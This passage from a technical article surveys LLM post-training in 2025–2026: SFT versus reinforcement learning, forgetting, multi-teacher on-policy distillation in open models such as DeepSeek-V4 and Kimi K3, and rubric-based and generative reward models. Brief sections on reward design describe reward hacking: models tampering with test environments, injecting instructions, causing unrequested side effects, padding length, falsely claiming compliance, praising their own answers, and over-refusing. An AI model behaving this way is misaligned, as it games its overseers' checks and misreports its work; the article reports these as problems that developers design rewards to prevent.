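*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case against SFT. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt stated the rule each time. Other tests kept the rules but changed the city or the colour of the cards.

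Both methods started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal amounts of computing. These are the scores under the changed conditions:

| Change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of direction, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
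| Type of direction, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT hurt performance in all six cases. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is what we would expect if the model kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt asked for. Reinforcement learning helped in all six, though its gains under the new card values were small and depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. Its score on the text version rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one.

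Every successful reinforcement learning run in the paper started after some SFT, so its title suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiments support. When Chu and colleagues tried the text version of the card game without SFT, all runs failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer, so there was nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under new rules once the model had been through too much SFT.

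The narrow training data also matters, because every SFT example followed a single rule and the model could fit them all without using the rule in the prompt. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), SFT on chains of thought with varied prompts can generalise better than reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting

A model can also lose skills unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then retested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. SFT reached similar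 scores on the new task but eroded old skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, for which the SFT examples came from DeepSeek-R1.

The KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. In a small image-recognition network that the team could train many times, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had produced the model. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

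How much a model forgot depended on whose text it trained on. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that samples the model's own answers and trains only on the correct ones, with no penalty for wrong ones. Models trained this way forgot as little as those trained with GRPO. Models trained with a method that penalised wrong answers, but took all its text from other sources, forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. When the team fine-tuned a fresh model on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the fresh model forgot no more than the other had. A laboratory can therefore avoid much of the forgetting by choosing examples close to what the model would already write, although the model learns less from such examples.

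Results from larger models are mixed. After training without a KL penalty, Magistral Medium's score rose from 86.8 to 87.4 on Mistral's version of IFEval and from 87.2 to 87.4 on a test of calling software functions. Its scores on several tests with images also improved, although Mistral had trained it only on text. But R1-Zero's training lowered its IFEval score by 12 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old skills. If the KL rule holds at that scale, R1-Zero should have moved much further from its starting point than Magistral Medium did. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off for SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, but they say the behaviour of frontier-scale models is unknown.

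### Why a good score after SFT can mislead

Laboratories often choose the fine-tuned model with the best test scores to start reinforcement learning from. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They varied the SFT data and the number of passes through it, then applied GRPO and averaged the results over seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning.

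Repetition was one reason that higher scores after SFT did not always lead to higher scores after reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a model trained repeatedly on fewer examples scored 5 points higher on MATH-500 after SFT than a model trained on varied examples, but about 6 points lower after reinforcement learning. Training on short examples had a similar effect. SFT scores rose quickly because short examples resemble what the model already writes, but models trained on them gained less from reinforcement learning and finished lower than models trained on a random selection.

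Pass@64 predicted the final result much better than the single-attempt score did. When Kang and colleagues ranked models trained on different datasets, the single-attempt score had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the final result (1 would be a perfect match), while the correlation for pass@64 was 0.94 with Llama and 0.98 with Mistral-Nemo-12B. This makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones, because pass@64 counts the occasional successes.

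*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) changes the SFT loss instead of the data. An earlier method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. This cancels the huge implied reward for unlikely text, but it also creates a feedback loop in which tokens that are already likely get more weight, become more likely and then get still more weight. PriFT instead uses probabilities from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. One version, PriFT-prob, weights tokens by these probabilities, and the other, PriFT-mass, drops the tokens that are least plausible under the frozen copy.

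The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions with each method and then ran the same reinforcement learning on every version. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Fine-tuning method | Single attempt after SFT | Pass@16 after SFT | Single attempt after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 23.2 | 55.0 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 57.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
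| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 63.8 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 65.6 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

DFT was 13 points ahead of plain SFT before reinforcement learning and 3 points behind afterwards. Its initial lead in pass@16 was narrow, a sign that it had mostly concentrated the model on solutions it already favoured. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, DFT was still 3 points ahead of plain SFT after reinforcement learning. PriFT-mass had the best single-attempt score on both models, before and after reinforcement learning. All four starting points had been through SFT, so the experiment can help in choosing a kind of SFT but not in deciding whether to skip it.

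A better SFT score is still some evidence of a better final result. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested another modified form of SFT on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT checkpoints that did better before reinforcement learning generally stayed ahead after it.

### When SFT helps

Whether SFT helps depends first on how capable the model already is. The survey of SFT for reasoning describes research in which SFT helped reinforcement learning mainly when the base model was weak, and could do harm when it was strong. Kang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained two models the same way. Adding SFT examples raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's final score, measured after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored much higher after SFT, but its final score stayed about the same, and repeating the examples lowered it. Qwen3-4B-Base is the smaller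 model, so parameter count alone doesn't determine whether SFT helps. Qwen base models already follow instructions to some degree, which leaves SFT less to add.

The choice of SFT examples can reverse the result, even for Qwen3-4B-Base. Kang and colleagues got their best final scores with this model by training on the longest solutions, or on an equal mix of the longest and shortest. Results from other studies vary just as widely. In the PriFT experiments, plain SFT lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's average score from 29.9 to 23.2. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT on different data raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 24.0 to 45.3, and GRPO then raised it to 51.7. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 18.0 to 32.5 with SFT, then to 35.1 with GRPO. The two studies used different tests, but it is hard to explain by the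 tests alone why SFT lowered scores in one study and raised them in the other.

Variety matters as well as length. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment with made-up symbols, only the models that had seen two solution methods went on to exceed 95%.

Too much or too little SFT can hurt performance after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that eight passes through the same data took four times as much compute as two and gave better scores after SFT, but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. The survey likewise reports that early SFT checkpoints make better starting points than later ones. But when Mistral-Nemo-12B was trained on only a small number of short examples, it did worse than with no SFT, both before and after reinforcement learning, and recovered as the number of examples grew.

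SFT helps most on tasks the model almost never solves. With 16 answers per group, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% gives reinforcement learning about nine times as many groups to learn from. Once the model solves a task in 15% of attempts, nearly every group already contains a correct answer, so SFT can add few more such groups. It may still improve format or readability, as it did for R1, though it also somewhat reduced mathematical performance compared with R1-Zero.

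Errors in training software have added to the disagreement. Several research groups have proposed alternatives to running SFT and then reinforcement learning, such as mixing the two in one stage. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that some of the advantages claimed for these alternatives came from bugs, and that plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best once researchers had fixed the bugs. It also cites work in which reinforcement learning alone beat several combinations, including SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

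Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest controlled comparison used a model with 32 billion. An obvious reason is the compute that larger models require. Kang and colleagues used more than a million processor-hours on models of up to 12 billion parameters, over six times as many as DeepSeek used for the entire post-training of R1-Zero and R1, though on older processors. A strong frontier base model might need less SFT than these small models because it solves more problems unaided. But laboratories also train frontier models on harder tasks, which they rarely solve unaided, so we can't tell from the small-scale results which effect is larger.

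## How do the open models of 2026 combine the stages?

Every flagship pipeline described below still includes supervised fine-tuning. The main change since DeepSeek-R1 is in the reinforcement learning. Several laboratories now train a separate specialist for each kind of task, instead of finishing with one run that covers them all. They then merge the specialists into a single model using a technique called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Interconnects traces this use of the technique to MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi released in January 2026.

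### How one student learns from several teachers

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Xiaomi's model. It starts with ordinary SFT on examples from every domain. One copy of the fine-tuned model per domain then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward suited to that domain. The reward comes from an answer key in mathematics and from a sandbox that runs the code in software engineering. The trained copies then become the teachers, with their weights frozen.

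The student starts from the same fine-tuned model as the teachers. It writes its own answer to a prompt from one of the domains. At each position in that answer, the teacher for that domain computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A mathematics prompt goes only to the mathematics teacher, so the student never gets conflicting targets from two teachers on the same question.

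The loss is the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher:

L = average over the student's answers of (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, t runs over its positions, and v runs over the possible next tokens. Given the prompt and everything the student has written so far, the student gives token v the probability p(v) and the teacher gives it q(v). This is the KL term from RLHF with a teacher in place of the reference model, but here it is the whole objective.

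Suppose a student has just made a slip in an equation, and only two tokens could follow:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log (teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.98 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.7 | +1.25 |

The divergence at this position is 0.8 × 0.98 − 0.2 × 1.25, or about 0.53. If training moves the student to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence falls to 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. A real vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, so Ma and colleagues usually use only the token the student generated, with its value in the last column as the advantage. The update makes "So" less likely if the student generated it, or "Wait" more likely if the student generated that instead.

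Distillation gives each token its own advantage, unlike GRPO, so a good step in a failed solution can still become more likely. The student can also learn from problems it never solves, because the teacher scores every token of a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues sampled only one answer per prompt during distillation, compared with eight during reinforcement learning. The teacher only scores text and doesn't generate any, so it added almost nothing to the running time.

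DeepSeek trained its small versions of R1 on text that R1 generated, whereas in on-policy distillation the student learns from text it generates itself, including the mistakes it is likely to repeat in use.

### Why laboratories separated the domains

Training a model on every task at once becomes harder as tasks are added. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a large open model, describes a reinforcement learning stage that covered mathematics, code, search, office work, safety, chat and about ten other areas. Each area supplied only a small part of any batch, which weakened the training signal for every area and made them hard to balance. Ma and colleagues add that the signals can interfere, so one skill improves as another declines.

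According to Interconnects, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), combined them using SFT on their outputs, and finished with one mixed GRPO run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed run in the next model.

Training specialists separately also suits a large company, because one team can change its rewards or restart a failed run without disturbing the others. Ma and colleagues list this independence among the main advantages. In the Interconnects discussion, Lambert and Timbers similarly consider the scale of modern post-training partly a problem of organising people.

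Ma and colleagues compared distillation with three other methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, using mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the fine-tuned model each method kept in a single model. Distillation kept 94%, mixed reinforcement learning kept 88%, and SFT on the specialists' answers kept 82%. Training on the domains one after another kept 78%, partly because mathematics scores fell while the model was learning software engineering.

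Distillation's lead over mixed training is modest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, distillation scored 50.4% and mixed training 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500 in a single test run. On AIME 2025, mixed training was slightly ahead. Distillation needed far fewer answers to reach the specialists' level, about 25,000 in instruction-following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But those figures exclude the 150,000 to 175,000 answers used to train each teacher. The whole pipeline therefore used at least as many answers as the mixed run, and its advantages are less interference and work that teams can do in parallel.

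The method also worked on MiMo-V2-Flash itself, which has 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 84.4%, compared with 82.6% for the teacher and 76.9% before distillation. It fell short by 0.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.2 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, so merging lost very little performance at this scale. However, Ma and colleagues compared the method with mixed training only on the smaller model, so their results don't show that distillation was the better choice for the larger one.

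### When the student falls short of its teachers

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, got a much worse result from what they describe as the standard method. They used SmolLM3-3B, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, and trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction-following. The two studies compute the share of the specialists' gain in slightly different ways, but the contrast is large:

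| Method of combining the specialists' skills | Ma and colleagues (30B) | Gao and colleagues (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning, no specialists | 88% | 49% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% | 72% |
| On-policy distillation, standard form | 94% | 36% |
| On-policy distillation with Gao and colleagues' corrections | – | 83% |

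When Gao and colleagues distilled each specialist into its own student, the three students together kept 88% of the gain. The loss came from distilling all three specialists into one model, not from the specialists themselves, and was largest in instruction-following.

Answer length explains much of it. Instruction-following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the training tokens, because its answers are short while solutions in mathematics and code run to thousands of tokens. A loss summed over tokens therefore gives the short tasks almost no weight. The balance also shifted during training, as the student caught up with some teachers sooner than with others. The team also made several updates from each batch of answers, and the student's recorded probabilities were out of date after the first update.

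Gao and colleagues corrected each problem separately. They gave every domain a target share of the training signal, shifted more of that signal to the domains where the student was furthest from its teacher, and recomputed the student's probabilities before every update. Together these changes raised the share from 36% to 83%.

Ma and colleagues' loss already divides by the length of the answer (the factor 1/n), so a reply of 200 tokens counts as much as a proof of 10,000. This probably accounts for much of the gap between the studies, although the models also differ in size and training data. The same division favours long wrong answers in GRPO, but here it keeps long tasks from outweighing short ones.

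Task arithmetic subtracts the fine-tuned model's weights from each specialist's and adds the differences to one model. It did surprisingly well in both studies and needs almost no further training. Ma and colleagues consider it unreliable because the result depends heavily on how much of each difference is added, but it beat both mixed training and standard distillation on the 3-billion-parameter model.

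A stronger teacher can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger model that was not derived from the student's checkpoint. At the start of training, its divergence from the student was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the original teacher. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% before any distillation to 51.6%. When the team compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the sampled one, training collapsed at around step 18 and the score dropped to 0.4%. With the original teacher, both methods had worked about equally well.

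SFT is less sensitive than on-policy distillation to where the text comes from. DeepSeek greatly improved Qwen models by fine-tuning them on R1's solutions, although R1 had a different base model and training history. A lab therefore has a reason to use SFT first when learning from another lab's model, and to save on-policy distillation for its own specialist models.

Distillation may also pass on skills better than facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested the two separately using invented facts. Each fact was a random table that assigned a digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise it. The student had learned 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, feeding each result into the next step. One teacher had learned five more tables. Another had learned no extra tables but could solve branching problems, in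 which a model must hold one result while it works out another.

Across four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, students distilled from the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had never practised, compared with 0.7% without a more skilled teacher. Students distilled from the first teacher correctly answered only 13.1% of questions about the new tables, and 0.5% when every step of a chain needed a new table. On ordinary benchmarks, distillation raised mathematics scores by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

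Tang and Yang trace this to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token that the student almost never writes has little influence. Forward KL uses the teacher's probability instead. If a question has two possible digits as answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while the student gives it 0.1%, forward KL pushes the student's internal score for that digit about 86 times as hard as reverse KL. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, the students learned many more of the new facts.

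This limit matters less for a pipeline like Xiaomi's, where all the teachers come from one fine-tuned model and have nearly the same factual knowledge. It could matter more for DeepSeek-V4, where each specialist had its own round of SFT on domain data. If the result holds for large models, DeepSeek's merged model may have lost some of what a single specialist had memorised.

Studies also disagree on whether on-policy distillation lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Tang and Yang describe earlier work on Qwen3 in which distillation raised pass@64 in mathematics, while reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint left it unchanged. In other studies, the model from before distillation caught up with the distilled model when given enough attempts, much as base models catch up with their versions trained by reinforcement learning.

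### Pipelines that merge specialists

MiMo-V2-Flash has the simplest pipeline of this type, with one shared round of SFT, about six specialists and a single round of distillation.

DeepSeek-V4 comes in two sizes, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work (multi-step tasks that use software tools), DeepSeek fine-tuned a specialist model on examples from that domain, then applied GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different penalties for length, so that users can choose between quick answers and longer reasoning. Where no program could check the answer, a generative reward model supplied the reward. DeepSeek then distilled more than ten specialists into a single model.

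DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found that comparing them only on the token the student wrote gives a noisy estimate and often makes training unstable. Storing 100,000 probabilities per position for ten teachers would take too much memory, so it stores each teacher's final internal state and recomputes the probabilities as needed. Ma and colleagues saw no gain from comparing more tokens, but they used only 64 per position and a much smaller model.

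Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist teachers in-house, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. *Kimi K3*, another summary of the technical report, places SFT before the reinforcement learning and distillation after it. It also notes that Moonshot caps the reward for any single token. Ma and colleagues use a similar cap of 5, which takes effect only when one model assigns a token about 150 times the probability that the other does. Moonshot's launch announcement, Kimi (2026), confirms the SFT stage by describing training with compressed number formats "from the SFT stage onward".

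NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) keeps the mixed run that DeepSeek removed. After SFT, NVIDIA ran reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on all domains together, and the resulting model became the student. NVIDIA then distilled more than ten specialist models into it over two rounds. For the second round, NVIDIA trained new teachers from the first round's student and reused some of the old ones. In areas without a specialist, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student from before distillation, which helps the student keep its existing skills there.

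Ma and colleagues also ran a second round, in which they trained new mathematics and instruction-following teachers from their distilled student, then distilled again. This raised the student's gain from 94% to 99% of the original specialists' gain.

SFT is now a far bigger stage than it was for DeepSeek-R1, which used 800,000 examples in its main round. For mathematics and competitive programming alone, NVIDIA collected about 7.2 million worked solutions, written mostly by open models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. Another 370,000 conversations show a model working in a computer terminal. NVIDIA filters such records by how the model worked as well as by the result. It removed software repairs in which the model kept cycling between editing and testing without progress, never ran a test, or left debugging code in the finished patch.

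NVIDIA's later recipes vary with model size. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that went through two stages of SFT, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, RLHF and multi-teacher distillation. The extra teachers in the distillation specialised in video, using tools on images, and alignment. The 30-billion-parameter Lightning had only one stage of SFT and one of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

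The same report describes a test of mid-training. Before any post-training, NVIDIA trained Super's base model on 65 billion tokens of software-engineering material, including whole code repositories and records of agents at work. It then applied the same SFT to the versions from before and after this phase. The extra phase raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 48.4% to 61.8% when the model worked through OpenAI's Codex software, and the score on DeepSWE, a harder test of long programming tasks, from 6.4% to 10.4%.

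One model released in November leaves out reinforcement learning with rewards. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model for semiconductor engineering whose four teachers learned by SFT alone. The student also went through SFT, then learned from the teachers on answers it generated itself. The developers used forward KL, which suits a model that has to take in specialist knowledge. They averaged the loss within each type of task before combining the averages, which avoids the length problem that Gao and colleagues found. On hardware-programming tests, Micius-Flash averaged 64.2%, about 15 points above a general model of the same size. However, Micius-Flash appears to start from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, so reinforcement learning at Alibaba may already have shaped its weights.

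### Pipelines without multi-teacher distillation

Other laboratories got strong results with different methods. Z.ai trained GLM-5 (February 2026) with SFT and then three stages of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agent work, then for general use. Training in sequence risks the forgetting that Ma and colleagues saw when they trained domains one after another. Interconnects' outline of GLM-5 includes distillation between stages, which could restore skills that a later stage had weakened.

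Moonshot used a simpler method for the predecessor of Kimi K3, half a year before it moved to nine specialists. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text and images together. Its "zero-vision SFT" used only text, and joint reinforcement learning on text and images followed. The model therefore learned to handle visual tasks in post-training without any visual demonstrations in its SFT data. This is a narrow case of reinforcement learning teaching a skill without SFT demonstrations of it, though the model had already learned the format of an answer from text and had seen many images in pretraining.

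Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) is closer to DeepSeek-R1. According to Interconnects, Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from a mid-trained base, one of them in science and mathematics. It then combined their skills in one model through SFT on their solutions, and finished with another run of reinforcement learning. This SFT serves the same purpose as the distillation step in DeepSeek-V4, but the student learns from text the specialists generated rather than text it generated itself.

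The Allen Institute built Olmo 3 (late 2025) with the recipe it had used for Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Lambert, who worked on the model, told Interconnects that the team had added reasoning to this recipe because that was easier than rebuilding the one DeepSeek used for R1, and that this choice probably limited how far the model could improve. The organisation's size also kept the recipe simple. But Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's approach would have helped much with models of Olmo's size (7 to 32 billion parameters).

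The table gives the order of the stages after the base model:

| Model | Stages, in order |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | SFT; DPO; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Six reinforcement-learned specialists; SFT on their outputs; mixed reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January 2026) | SFT; about six reinforcement-learned specialists; on-policy distillation |
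| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | SFT on text; joint reinforcement learning on text and images |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT; reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agent work, then general use |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026) | More than ten specialists, each with SFT and then GRPO; on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | SFT; mixed reinforcement learning; on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, in two rounds |
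| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Three reinforcement-learned specialists; SFT on their outputs; final reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | SFT; nine reinforcement-learned specialists; on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | Two stages of SFT; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and RLHF; specialists; on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (October 2026) | SFT; reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
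| Micius-Flash (November 2026) | Four specialists trained by SFT; SFT for the student; on-policy distillation |

### Where reinforcement learning from the base model survives

None of these released models skips SFT. Reinforcement learning from the base model is still used mainly in research, where it makes the effects of a training method easier to isolate. Olmo 3 has an RL-Zero branch for this purpose. The trillion-parameter Ring-2.5-1T-Zero shows that the approach still works at large scale, although its developers fine-tuned the finished version.

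Reinforcement learning from the base model can also produce training data, as it did for R1, and MAI-Thinking-1 may be a more recent example. Interconnects lists no supervised fine-tuning before Microsoft's three specialist runs, so the specialists may have started directly from the mid-trained base. The released model would then have been trained on their solutions. But Interconnects also omits Nemotron 3 Ultra's mixed reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA's report describes, so a missing stage is weak evidence that Microsoft skipped it. Xiaomi and DeepSeek both fine-tune their specialists before reinforcement learning.

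The published comparisons can't show how much a frontier model would lose without SFT. Both Ma and colleagues and Gao and colleagues varied how they combined skills, but they started every version from a fine-tuned model. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, SFT raised the average score over the three domains from 7.1 to 25.7, and the specialists trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 32.4. SFT therefore supplied about three-quarters of the total gain. The proportion would probably be smaller at the frontier, because a 3-billion-parameter base model that solves about 2% of AIME problems has much more to learn from examples than a frontier base model does.

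Laboratories have at least two practical reasons to keep the supervised fine-tuning stage anyway. First, on-policy distillation works best when the student and its teachers begin close together, as they do when they share a fine-tuned model. Second, laboratories can now collect millions of checked solutions from open models that have already been through reinforcement learning, whereas in January 2025 R1-Zero had to find long chains of reasoning largely by trial and error. Starting again from the base would use computing time to rediscover methods that those solutions already contain. MiMo-V2-Flash scored 89.3% on AIME 2025 before distillation from its specialist models and 94.1% afterwards.

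## What is human feedback still used for?

Most of the reinforcement learning in these pipelines relies on an answer key or a set of tests, but much of what people want from an assistant has neither. No program can tell whether a condolence letter has the right tone, whether a short story is good, or whether advice suits the person who asked for it. Laboratories still use reinforcement learning for these requests, but several have changed how they score the answers. InstructGPT's reward model gave each answer a single number. In newer pipelines, a language model often reads the answer, compares it with written criteria and explains its verdict before scoring. People still write some of the criteria and label some of the examples used to train this judge.

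### Tasks without an answer key

A simple check isn't enough to judge how a model handles a risky request. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, lists several good ways to respond, such as offering a helpline, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering the harmless part and ignoring the rest. A program that rewarded refusals would teach the model to refuse too often, and one that rewarded compliance would be worse.

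NVIDIA handled part of this problem with written safety guidelines. It sorted risky prompts by the type of response the guidelines called for, then generated SFT examples whose reasoning explains why the request may be unsafe and what the answer should respect. Reinforcement learning later included one set of tasks to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to resist jailbreaks. In this case, human judgement shaped the model mainly through the guidelines, without anyone comparing pairs of answers.

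Other requests are partly checkable. If a user asks for a polite rejection letter of under 150 words, a program can count the words but can't judge the politeness. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model in the Kimi series, describes using code to check requirements like length and a language model to check those like politeness. Moonshot also added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, since a language model judging the answer could accept the claim.

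### Grading an answer with a rubric

A rubric divides quality into separate criteria. For the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old", a rubric might have four requirements:

- People flew to the moon in a rocket.
- They walked on it and came home.
- A six-year-old would know every word.
- The answer has at most five sentences.

It might also have one prohibition, which Moonshot uses in its own rubrics: the answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question. Suppose the reward is the share of requirements met, minus 0.25 for breaking the prohibition. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) uses a reward of this general form to train a model on tasks with software tools. It also calculates advantages without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Four answers to the moon-landing prompt would then compare like this:

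| Answer | Requirements met | Opens with praise | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, simple and short | 4 of 4 | No | 1.00 | +0.31 |
| The same, after "Great question!" | 4 of 4 | Yes | 0.75 | +0.06 |
| Accurate, but long and technical | 2 of 4 | No | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Simple and short, but about the moon's phases | 2 of 4 | No | 0.50 | −0.19 |

The second answer breaks the rule, but it and its compliment still become slightly more likely because its score is above the group's average. If the penalty were 0.5, its advantage would be −0.13 and the compliment would become less likely. The last two answers get the same score, although most people would prefer a difficult explanation of the moon landing to an easy one about something else. Whoever sets the points therefore makes, before seeing any answers, many of the judgements that a contractor used to make by comparing them.

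Some faults should outweigh any amount of good work. In the tool-use tasks, the reward drops to 0.25c − 0.25, where c is the share of requirements met, if the model causes an unrequested side effect. A model that meets every requirement but also deletes an unrelated file gets 0, the same as a model that achieves nothing. Trying to reach the system behind the simulated environment, or to inject instructions, results in a reward of −0.25 however well the model does the rest of the task. These rules are meant to discourage reward hacking, since a model with access to software might otherwise earn points by tampering with the test.

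### From a single score to a written judgement

Somebody or something has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. A scalar reward model, the type used for InstructGPT, produces only a number, while a generative reward model writes an assessment first. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes a generative reward model that receives a conversation and two possible answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them.

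During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and the judge compared every pair, making 120 comparisons per prompt. With 128 prompts per step, that came to more than 15,000 comparisons per step. People could not label answers at that rate, so their choices now train the judge, which labels the answers.

Developers can also train the judge with reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training one on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences, and on votes by Chatbot Arena users, along with synthetic safety examples. When people have already chosen between two answers, the judge's verdict can be checked against their choice, even if the task is open-ended. The Nemotron judge's scores on two public tests of reward models rose steadily during training.

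*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites research in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than Bradley–Terry models, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. One likely reason is that a judge that works through an answer can find mistakes even when the tone is confident. But written judgements don't eliminate reward hacking. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA had to adjust the rewards for length and add a bonus for answers that were both good and concise, because answers otherwise quickly grew longer.

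For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA trained a judge that follows written principles, and used those principles to guide the model's behaviour on safety and on questions about its identity. This resembles the method of *Constitutional AI*, but NVIDIA's judge was also trained on human preferences, including some the company had recently collected.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot went a step further in July 2025 by having Kimi K2 judge its own answers. During SFT, it trained the model on a mixture of public and in-house preference data so that it could start out as a competent critic. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to a general request, then acted as critic and ranked them by comparing pairs against three kinds of rubric:

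- **Core rubrics** apply to every conversation and cover clarity, natural dialogue and an objective tone without flattery.
- **Prescriptive rubrics** forbid particular tricks.
- **Human-annotated rubrics** come from Moonshot's data team, which wrote them for specific kinds of instruction.

One of the prescriptive rules bans sentences that explain why the answer is good or how well it meets the request. Such sentences do little for the user but could lead a language model grading the answer to give it a higher score.

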